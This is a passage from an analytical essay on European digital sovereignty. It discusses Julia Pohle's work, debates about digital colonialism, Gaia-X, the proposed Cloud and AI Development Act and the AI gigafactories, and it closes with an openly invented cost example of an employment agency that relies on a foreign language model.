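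Other evidence fits her account less well. In November 2025, France and Germany convened a summit on European digital sovereignty. Its final declaration, quoted in the Atlantic Council's 2026 report, calls digital sovereignty a cornerstone of "economic resilience, social prosperity, competitiveness and security". Most of that list is about the economy. Her explanation also overlaps with the protectionist one. People who fear dependence on foreign companies will often want European companies to replace them, and critics call helping the European companies do so protectionism. Pohle's short essay doesn't provide a way to distinguish the two motives in a particular law.

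The effects of these measures need a separate defence, and Europe has one for some of them. American companies supply the overwhelming majority of digital services in the EU, so even a neutral rule would fall mostly on them, and a large total of fines is little proof of discrimination. Showing discrimination would require finding a European company that did the same thing and was not penalised. The Commission has also investigated AliExpress, Temu and TikTok under the DSA, as well as several pornography platforms based in Europe. The French tax is harder to defend, because a government that sets a threshold usually knows which companies are above it.

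Christakis proposes a test that considers both motives and effects. A restriction on data flows should be proportionate to the risk, given the kind of data and the likelihood of foreign access, and a government should not localise data if a less disruptive measure would do. The dependencies Pohle describes help with the first part of this test because they are real risks, but they don't show that a given measure reduces those risks. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, for example, an American court can order a company with a presence in the United States to hand over data that it stores abroad. A German hospital that moves its records to an American company's servers in Frankfurt would satisfy a localisation rule but still be exposed to that law. To avoid this, it would need a supplier outside American jurisdiction. Requiring such a supplier would protect the records better but discriminate more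 against foreign companies, and Europe's motives don't determine whether that trade-off is worthwhile.

### Advice to the Bundestag

Pohle had to be more practical when she advised the German parliament a few weeks before the essay appeared. The government was preparing a strategy for international digital policy, and the Bundestag's digital committee held a hearing on the subject on 18 October 2023. In her written statement for the hearing, *Schriftliche Stellungnahme für den Ausschuss für Digitales des Deutschen Bundestages*, Pohle (2023) describes digital sovereignty as a middle way between control by outsiders and autarky, in which a country would depend on nobody. On this view, a buyer of foreign technology can remain sovereign as long as it can still make its own decisions.

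She notes that digital policy lacks a clear object of protection, such as health or education, and that at least five German ministries share responsibility for its international side. Better coordination would help with that, but it would not resolve three conflicts she finds within the pursuit of digital sovereignty.

Security, economic and civil liberties goals conflict. For example, a government that monitors communications to fight crime at home weakens its own case for privacy and free internet access abroad. These conflicts are harder to resolve because in the German debate the term "digital sovereignty" covers the self-determination of states, businesses and individuals, which have different requirements. Pohle says politicians have to decide which of these goals comes first, but she doesn't rank them herself.

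The second conflict is Europe's position between the United States and China. Compared with the American approach, Europe wants more data protection and more state power to shape digital markets. Pohle considers it unresolved how this emphasis on sovereignty can coexist with an open internet and the multistakeholder bodies that coordinate it. She suggests that Germany distinguish between the internet's layers, because the administration of the global infrastructure can and should follow different principles from the regulation of data flows or commercial services. Germany could then support ICANN's management of domain names and still regulate online marketplaces strictly, which might also calm American concerns. However, the layers are not always easy to separate. For example, a government that blocks illegal websites through the domain name system is using the infrastructure to enforce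 a rule about content.

Europe wants far less control over information than China does and starts from different values, but both rely on state regulation and have normative and geopolitical ambitions. Pohle remarks that European countries find it increasingly hard to justify the claim that China's controls are less proportionate than European rules such as the DSA and the DMA, which also combine market regulation with such ambitions. She still calls the Chinese approach much more authoritarian. She advises Europe not to define its sovereignty purely by contrast with authoritarian states. She recommends that it talk to China in the United Nations and the G20 about what they have in common, without giving up its values, while working more closely with the United States.

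Europe has an answer to the problem, though Pohle doesn't spell it out in her statement. One criterion in the EU's 2020 guidance on 5G suppliers is whether a supplier's home government is democratically accountable. The Commission also wanted member states to consider whether anyone can challenge surveillance requests in court. Europeans could judge their own rules by the same criteria. A rule that looks much like a Chinese one on paper has different consequences if a company or a citizen can get a court to overturn it.

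The advice about Washington has held up less well. In Brussels in November 2025, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked a possible deal on steel and aluminium tariffs to the removal of EU digital rules. The US government wants those rules removed, so careful distinctions between layers are unlikely to satisfy it.

The third conflict Pohle identifies is between Europe's ambitions and its development policy. Germany promises to help partner countries digitalise without deepening existing inequalities and dependencies, and the EU's Global Gateway, its investment programme for infrastructure abroad, has similar aims. People in the Global South worry that Europe puts its own economic power first, and they have the same worry about China's projects and undersea cables built by companies. Pohle considers that worry "not unfounded" and says that, because of its colonial past, Europe has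 to take it especially seriously when exporting its regulations. She recommends cooperation between equals, local solutions that reflect local needs, and support for people from the Global South who want to take part in standards bodies.

She also wants public money to make open-source software and open data the standard choice, for example as a criterion in tenders in Germany and in development projects. This proposal is easier to defend against the charge of protectionism than most sovereignty measures. Suppliers from any country can meet the criterion by publishing their code, and the customer can hire someone else to maintain the system.

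### Beyond Europe

The essay and the statement mostly view digital sovereignty from Europe. *Unthinking Digital Sovereignty*, which Pohle wrote with Nanni and Santaniello in 2025, introduces a special issue that covers India, South Africa and Uganda as well as Europe, the United States and China. The issue also includes work on Indigenous communities, with a case study on Mexico. The three editors stress that emerging powers and Indigenous groups are developing their own ideas of digital sovereignty and trying to enforce them through technical arrangements, regulations or economic practices.

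They mention that some people still criticise such efforts as "disguised protectionism", but find that "digital sovereignty" now often stands for an orderly and secure digital sphere in which problems of rights, security and fair competition have finally been solved. The accusation fits some of the newer claimants poorly. An Indigenous community that wants to decide who may use data about its members usually has no software industry to protect, and may be in dispute with its own government. This also complicates Pohle's doubt of 2023, because sovereignty can mean protection from a state to such a community, even if it suggests state control to many Europeans.

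In 2026, there was a dispute over "digital colonialism" in Europe, where politicians and economists had begun to describe Europe itself as a colony. Wolfram Weimer, Germany's minister of state for culture, used the phrase in 2025 for AI companies that train their models on European cultural works without permission. The competition economist Cristina Caffarra told the Norwegian news site digi.no that Europe had become a digital colony by failing to build alternatives to American technology (Resvoll, 2026, *Kaller Europa for en digital koloni*).

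Hilbig and Dachwitz (2026), in *Nein, Europa ist keine Kolonie von Big Tech*, object that calling Europe a colony of Big Tech denies historical injustice. They agree that Europe is heavily dependent, but argue that it also profits from colonial relations. About three quarters of the world's cobalt, which is used in rechargeable batteries, comes from the Democratic Republic of Congo. Researchers have documented child labour, fatal accidents and forced evictions at the mines there. European companies also extract raw materials in the country, which has been a strategic raw materials partner of the EU since 2023. Some of Europe's electronic waste ends up on dumps in countries such as Ghana. Hilbig and Dachwitz also point to poorly paid workers in India, Kenya and the Philippines who label data for AI models and remove violent content from social media, some of them for European outsourcing firms.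 The World Bank estimate they cite, 154 to 435 million people, covers all online gig work, so the number doing these particular jobs must be smaller.

Renata Ávila Pinto, who heads the Open Knowledge Foundation, has used the term for nearly two decades and disagrees with them about its scope. In *Digital Colonialism* (2026), an interview in the Green European Journal, she says she has always seen it as a matter of one percent against everyone else, not of the Global South against the Global North. She says Europeans dislike hearing that a small group in California has colonised them, because they trust their laws and institutions to keep them safe.

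The two sides are partly talking about different things. Ávila Pinto means power over how people live and communicate, which a German can lack as much as a Ghanaian. Hilbig and Dachwitz mean an international order in which some countries bear the burdens of other countries' technology. In that second sense, Europe is hardly a colony. Christakis calls the EU the most powerful actor in the world in digital regulation, and in September 2025 the EU fined Google €2.95 billion. Pohle's writings of 2023 allow for both views. The essay describes Europe as dependent on stronger powers, while the statement describes it as a stronger power whose partners have reason to be wary.

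Whether Europe acts on that second role depends on how it spends its money. In *Digital sovereignty: Europe seeks new partners* (2026), an analysis for the Heinrich Böll Foundation, Sabine Muscat uses Pohle's distinction between the state, the economy and society. She warns that the EU must not build its competitiveness at its partners' expense. The Commission says that Global Gateway has mobilised more than €300 billion, of which about 13 percent has gone to digital projects. In March 2026, the European Parliament criticised the lack of transparency in how projects are chosen. Critics also complain that European telecommunications companies often invest in cities, which does little for rural areas with poor connections.

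Aline Blankertz (2026) of the SINE Foundation is harsher in *Digitale Souveränität*, where she argues that the EU's sovereignty plans copy Trump's belief that might makes right and even deepen dependencies. She wants people to shape technology collectively for the common good instead.

Muscat's recommendations are close to Pohle's. Muscat calls for open-source public services without high licence fees, local knowledge, and funding that companies and civil society groups in partner countries can get without being subsidiaries of European corporations. But the EU now states openly in its strategy that digital cooperation should serve its own economic interests, and it wants to promote exports alongside development loans. If Germany pays for software that an agency in Kenya can run and change by itself, the agency gains independence, but German companies may lose a customer.

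## From cloud to AI: digital sovereignty in data and compute policy up to 2026

At home, the EU now applies the idea of digital sovereignty to artificial intelligence, a subject that Pohle's main writings barely touch. In 2020, Pohle and Thiel expected the term to gain political currency because of "highly invasive digital technologies" such as AI. The word "invasive" suggests they were thinking more about what AI might do to people than about who would supply it. They wrote more about data localisation and the European cloud, and the EU's current AI plans build on both.

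In February 2026, Pohle was Markus Beckedahl's guest on the podcast of re:publica, a conference on digital society. The announcement, re:publica's *Digital Autonomy with Julia Pohle* (2026), lists the topics: what "digital autonomy" means, whether it is the right term, what civil society can contribute to autonomous infrastructure, and what people should learn from past failures. In May, according to re:publica, she joined two sessions at the conference. One was a panel on how the EU could free itself digitally, with the politicians Axel Voss and Alexandra Geese among the speakers. The other, with Marielle-Sophie Düh, was called "Digitale Souveränität: Das Bullshit Bingo". The announcements give topics and titles but not her answers, and none of them mentions AI, so they don't show what she thinks of European AI policy.

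### Why governments want data at home

Governments officially justify data localisation as protection from foreign spies and companies. In their essay, Pohle and Thiel mention two other motives that governments rarely admit: access for their own security services and revenue for local providers. By 2020, Brazil and India had put localisation proposals into practice only partly or for limited purposes.

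One law can serve all three motives, so it is hard to prove which of them is behind it. The motives are easier to tell apart when the government could have chosen another measure. For example, a tax office could encrypt its files, keep the keys and store the files abroad, and a foreign service that seized them couldn't read them. If the government still insists on local storage, it probably has a reason other than secrecy. That reason can be a good one, since encryption doesn't help an office whose foreign provider has cut it off.

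AI strengthens the protective argument, because an agency that uses AI has more reason to care who operates its servers than one that only stores archives on them. Stored files can stay encrypted, but a model normally has to work on readable data, so whoever runs the machines may be able to see it. Some chips can shield data even during processing, but then the user has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

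### What became of Gaia-X

France and Germany announced Gaia-X in 2019 as a European answer to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Small and medium-sized European cloud providers were to follow a shared standard and together offer an open, secure alternative that respected European data protection. Gaia-X had not yet launched when Pohle and Thiel wrote about it, but critics already complained that it offered no real innovation and would struggle to win customers from established providers.

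Gaia-X's members founded an association in Brussels that writes specifications and labels for cloud services and data sharing, rather than running a rival cloud. Amazon, Google and Microsoft joined. The French cloud provider Scaleway left in 2021, complaining that the project was reinforcing an unbalanced market. The association is still active. The Daily Squib's *Gaia-X Welcomes the EU Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) reports that it welcomed the EU's newest cloud proposal in June 2026.

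The market has not moved as Gaia-X's founders wanted. According to the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), EU providers' share of the European cloud market fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022 and has stagnated since. Three companies from outside the EU control over 70 percent of the market. These figures suggest that a common standard was not enough to make customers switch, but they don't show that Gaia-X did any harm, since part of the fall came before it existed.

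### Factories, gigafactories and a new law

The EU's newer plans put more emphasis on compute, the chips and data centres needed to train and run AI models. The smallest facilities are the AI factories, which are attached to public supercomputers. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories* counts 19 of them, along with 13 associated "antennas", and they give small companies and start-ups free support. (EuroHPC JU is the body through which the EU and its partner countries buy supercomputers.)

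The gigafactories would be much larger. On 30 July 2026, EuroHPC JU opened a call for up to seven. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) puts the minimum size at 75,000 AI chips each for four sites and 100,000 each for the other three, or at least 600,000 chips if all seven go ahead. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, reports that the gigafactories would more than double the EU's AI compute.

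The headline investment is €30 billion, about €10 billion of it public and the rest private. Most of the public money is not yet committed. Open Future puts the EU's firm commitment at around €1 billion, which member states are expected to match, so governments have secured roughly a fifteenth of the total. More EU money depends on the next long-term budget. Governments would mostly take part as customers. The EU and the participating states will jointly buy computing time from the private consortia, and the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* lists eighteen member states that have signed up to do so. The promise of a large public customer is meant to reassure private investors.

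No consortium has won a contract yet. The organisers extended the call a week before it was due to close on 12 November. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) now lists two deadlines, 3 December 2026 and 4 February 2027. The original timetable, with awards by early 2027 and construction starting that year, looks tight if bids can still arrive in February.

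The gigafactories would also run largely on American chips. The rules let consortia buy hardware from Europe or from "likeminded countries" and reserve part of the purchases for European start-ups. But as a follow-up to the EU's trade deal with the United States, the Commission has also signed letters of intent with the American manufacturers AMD, NVIDIA and Qualcomm, according to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*.

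The Commission proposed the legal part of the programme, the Cloud and AI Development Act, on 3 June 2026. It wants to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years, partly through special zones where developers get permits faster. It also wants public authorities to consider sovereignty when they buy cloud services. Member states would assess how much harm foreign control could do in each area of public work and assign the area to one of four "Union assurance levels". Authorities would then buy services that auditors have checked against the criteria for that level.

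The Commission gives two reasons for these rules. Foreign laws can force providers to hand over European data, and a foreign government's decision could interrupt their services. The second risk has little to do with privacy, and the Commission says that its data transfer agreement with the United States does not remove it.

Critics object to the proposal for opposite reasons. In *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*, a statement for a technology industry association, Kasper Peters (2026) argues that it discriminates against foreign providers. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, a report written with Zuzanna Warso of the think tank Open Future, Irion (2026) expects it to preserve the status quo. About 70 percent of public sector activities would fall into level 1, the least demanding. Level 2 would still allow "sovereign cloud" arrangements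 with the big American providers. Level 3 generally excludes foreign control, but the Commission could later make exceptions for "associated" countries.

Both complaints have some basis because they concern different levels. The Commission estimates that only 10 percent of uses would need the levels that exclude foreign providers, according to the University of Amsterdam's *EU plan for cloud and AI falls short on digital autonomy* (2026). For those uses, the law would deliberately discriminate against foreign providers. For most of the rest, an authority might have less freedom than now, because the rules would limit the extra requirements it can set. Irion, who also co-wrote the Amsterdam analysis, says this could stop public bodies from deliberately choosing a European alternative. If she is right, a law meant to strengthen these bodies' sovereignty would limit their choice of provider.

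The Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board also gave a negative second opinion on the evidence behind the proposal, but allowed officials to proceed (*Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act*). Parliament and the member states' governments must both still agree to the act before it becomes law. Parliament presented a report on it in November, according to Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026). Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) says that members want greater control over essential technologies and a domestic industry that can compete globally. In Pohle and Thiel's terms, the first aim is a claim for the state and the second is a claim for the economy.

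### Build, share or buy?

Politicians and companies often call the goal of such plans "sovereign AI", meaning that a country or region can develop and use AI on terms it controls. The phrase is as flexible as "digital sovereignty". Nvidia promotes "sovereign AI", and every government that builds its own AI data centres is a potential customer for Nvidia's chips.

Francesca Bria, an Italian innovation economist, wants Europe to build its own capacity. She led the 2025 report on the "EuroStack", a plan for European alternatives at every level from chips to cloud services and AI, at a cost of about €300 billion over ten years. The argument for working on all the levels together is that European chip designers need European cloud companies to buy their chips, and those companies need European customers. Public purchasing could supply the first customers. The University of Amsterdam puts the EU's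 annual spending on mostly American IT products and services at €264 billion. Redirecting a tenth of it would bring European suppliers about €26 billion a year, nearly as much as the whole gigafactory plan. But money does not guarantee competitive products, and Gaia-X showed how hard it is to get customers to move.

Researchers at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, favour managing interdependence through partners over making everything at home. Almost no country controls every step from minerals to finished models, so most must choose which dependencies to accept. A country can spread its purchases over several partners, or become good at something they need in return. The EU already has some tools for this. Its Data Act makes it easier for customers to change cloud providers, and in November 2025 the Commission opened three investigations into the cloud market under the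 Digital Markets Act. The approach works less well when one partner supplies nearly everything, and Europe can't easily spread its risk among three cloud companies that are all subject to the same government.

Mikołaj Barczentewicz warns Europe against restricting its own access to the best foreign models. He works with the International Center for Law & Economics, which generally prefers markets to regulation and often criticizes EU digital laws, but his argument still deserves an answer. A hospital or software company that has to use a weaker model is worse off every day, while the foreign interruption it is protecting itself against may never come. But even if Europe restricts nothing, it keeps access only as long as the supplier and its government allow it.

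A government could combine these positions by buying the best foreign model today, paying for a European fallback and signing agreements with Japan or Canada. The disagreement is mainly about how likely an interruption is, how quickly Europe could catch up, and how much it would lose by using a weaker model in the meantime.

Aline Blankertz, who accuses the EU of copying Trump's power politics, objects to the direction of the whole programme and thinks it deepens dependence. The chip purchases lend her some support, since a gigafactory that runs on American chips will need more of them when they wear out or become obsolete. The analysis from Amsterdam also supports her. Its co-author Plixavra Vogiatzoglou says that providers and developers from outside the EU would retain "a strong foothold" in the new data centres. But Europe would depend on American chips without the gigafactories too,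 because it would rent them from American clouds. Owning the machines at least lets Europeans decide who uses them. Blankertz's objection is stronger against the assumption that Europe needs this much AI. The Amsterdam researchers likewise doubt that the Commission has explained why data centres should come before other uses of energy, water and land.

### An employment agency and its model

The following example is invented, and the conclusions are not Pohle's, although they use her and Thiel's distinction between claims for the state, the economy and the individual. A German employment agency summarises applications for benefits with a closed American language model, which it can use but can't copy. The model runs on American chips in a data centre near Frankfurt. The data centre belongs to a European company that licenses its cloud software from an American provider.

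| Layer | Who gains self-determination | Which dependency remains |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Hardly anyone in Europe | An American manufacturer supplies replacements, under American export rules |
| Data centre | The state, because its courts can reach the operator; the European owner, which earns the fees | The agency depends on the owner's prices and reliability |
| Cloud software | The European operator, in daily running | The American provider controls licences and security updates |
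| Model | The agency, only within the terms of its contract | The developer can change, reprice or withdraw the model |
| Data | The agency, if nobody abroad can get at the records | Applicants depend on how the agency uses them |

The remaining dependencies differ in how quickly they could cause harm. If the United States stopped chip exports, the installed chips would keep working, and the agency might notice nothing for a year or two. Without security updates, the cloud software would become risky within weeks or months. The developer of a closed model could switch it off the same day. Yet Europe's investment plans focus mostly on the chips and the building, because the money is spent on those.

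The agency could reduce the most urgent risk by switching to an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Nobody could take back a copy the agency already had, and its staff or a local company could adapt it. The agency would still depend on someone else to develop the next version. If the operator also replaced its licensed software with open-source software, the agency could move everything to another European data centre. Neither change requires a European chip or model.

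The proposed act would deal with only some of this. Irion and Warso point out that the sovereignty assessment covers software but expressly excludes hardware, so the chips would not count against the service at any level. They also find that the proposal restricts foreign companies from training AI on data that the service generates, but doesn't explicitly extend this restriction to all customer data or expressly stop a provider from training on customer data within the EU. The applicants' records could therefore be used to train an AI model even if they stayed in Frankfurt.

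Even a fully European system might change little for the applicants. They can't choose another employment agency, and a model that reads every file could make it easier for officials to profile them. To gain any self-determination, they would need to know that the agency uses a model, be able to correct its summary, and have a person reconsider the decision. As citizens, they would also need a say in whether the agency should use such a model at all. Pohle and Thiel's categories are most useful here. They make it obvious that an official who calls the system "sovereign" because of the data centre has described a gain for the state and a European company, but none for the applicants.

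The agency can't decide what to buy from the categories alone. Suppose the agency would lose €50 million to delays and emergency work if the developer withdrew the American model. Switching entirely to European suppliers would cost an extra €2 million a year and cut that loss by €40 million, to €10 million. The switch pays for itself only if the yearly chance of a withdrawal is above 5 percent. Alternatively, the agency could keep the American model and have an open-weight model ready as a standby. If that costs €0.4 million a year and reduces the loss to €20 million, it pays for itself if the chance is above about 1.3 percent. Going from the standby to the full switch would cost another €1.6 million a year and reduce the loss by only another €10 million, which makes sense only if the chance is above 16 percent.

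With these invented figures, the cheap standby is the best choice over a wide range of risks. A different choice could be best with real figures, and someone would have to estimate the chance of a withdrawal, which depends more on American politics than on technology. The calculation also assumes that the models are equally good. If the replacement missed more of what applicants had written, some of them would lose benefits they were entitled to, and the agency would have to weigh that harm against the value of its independence.
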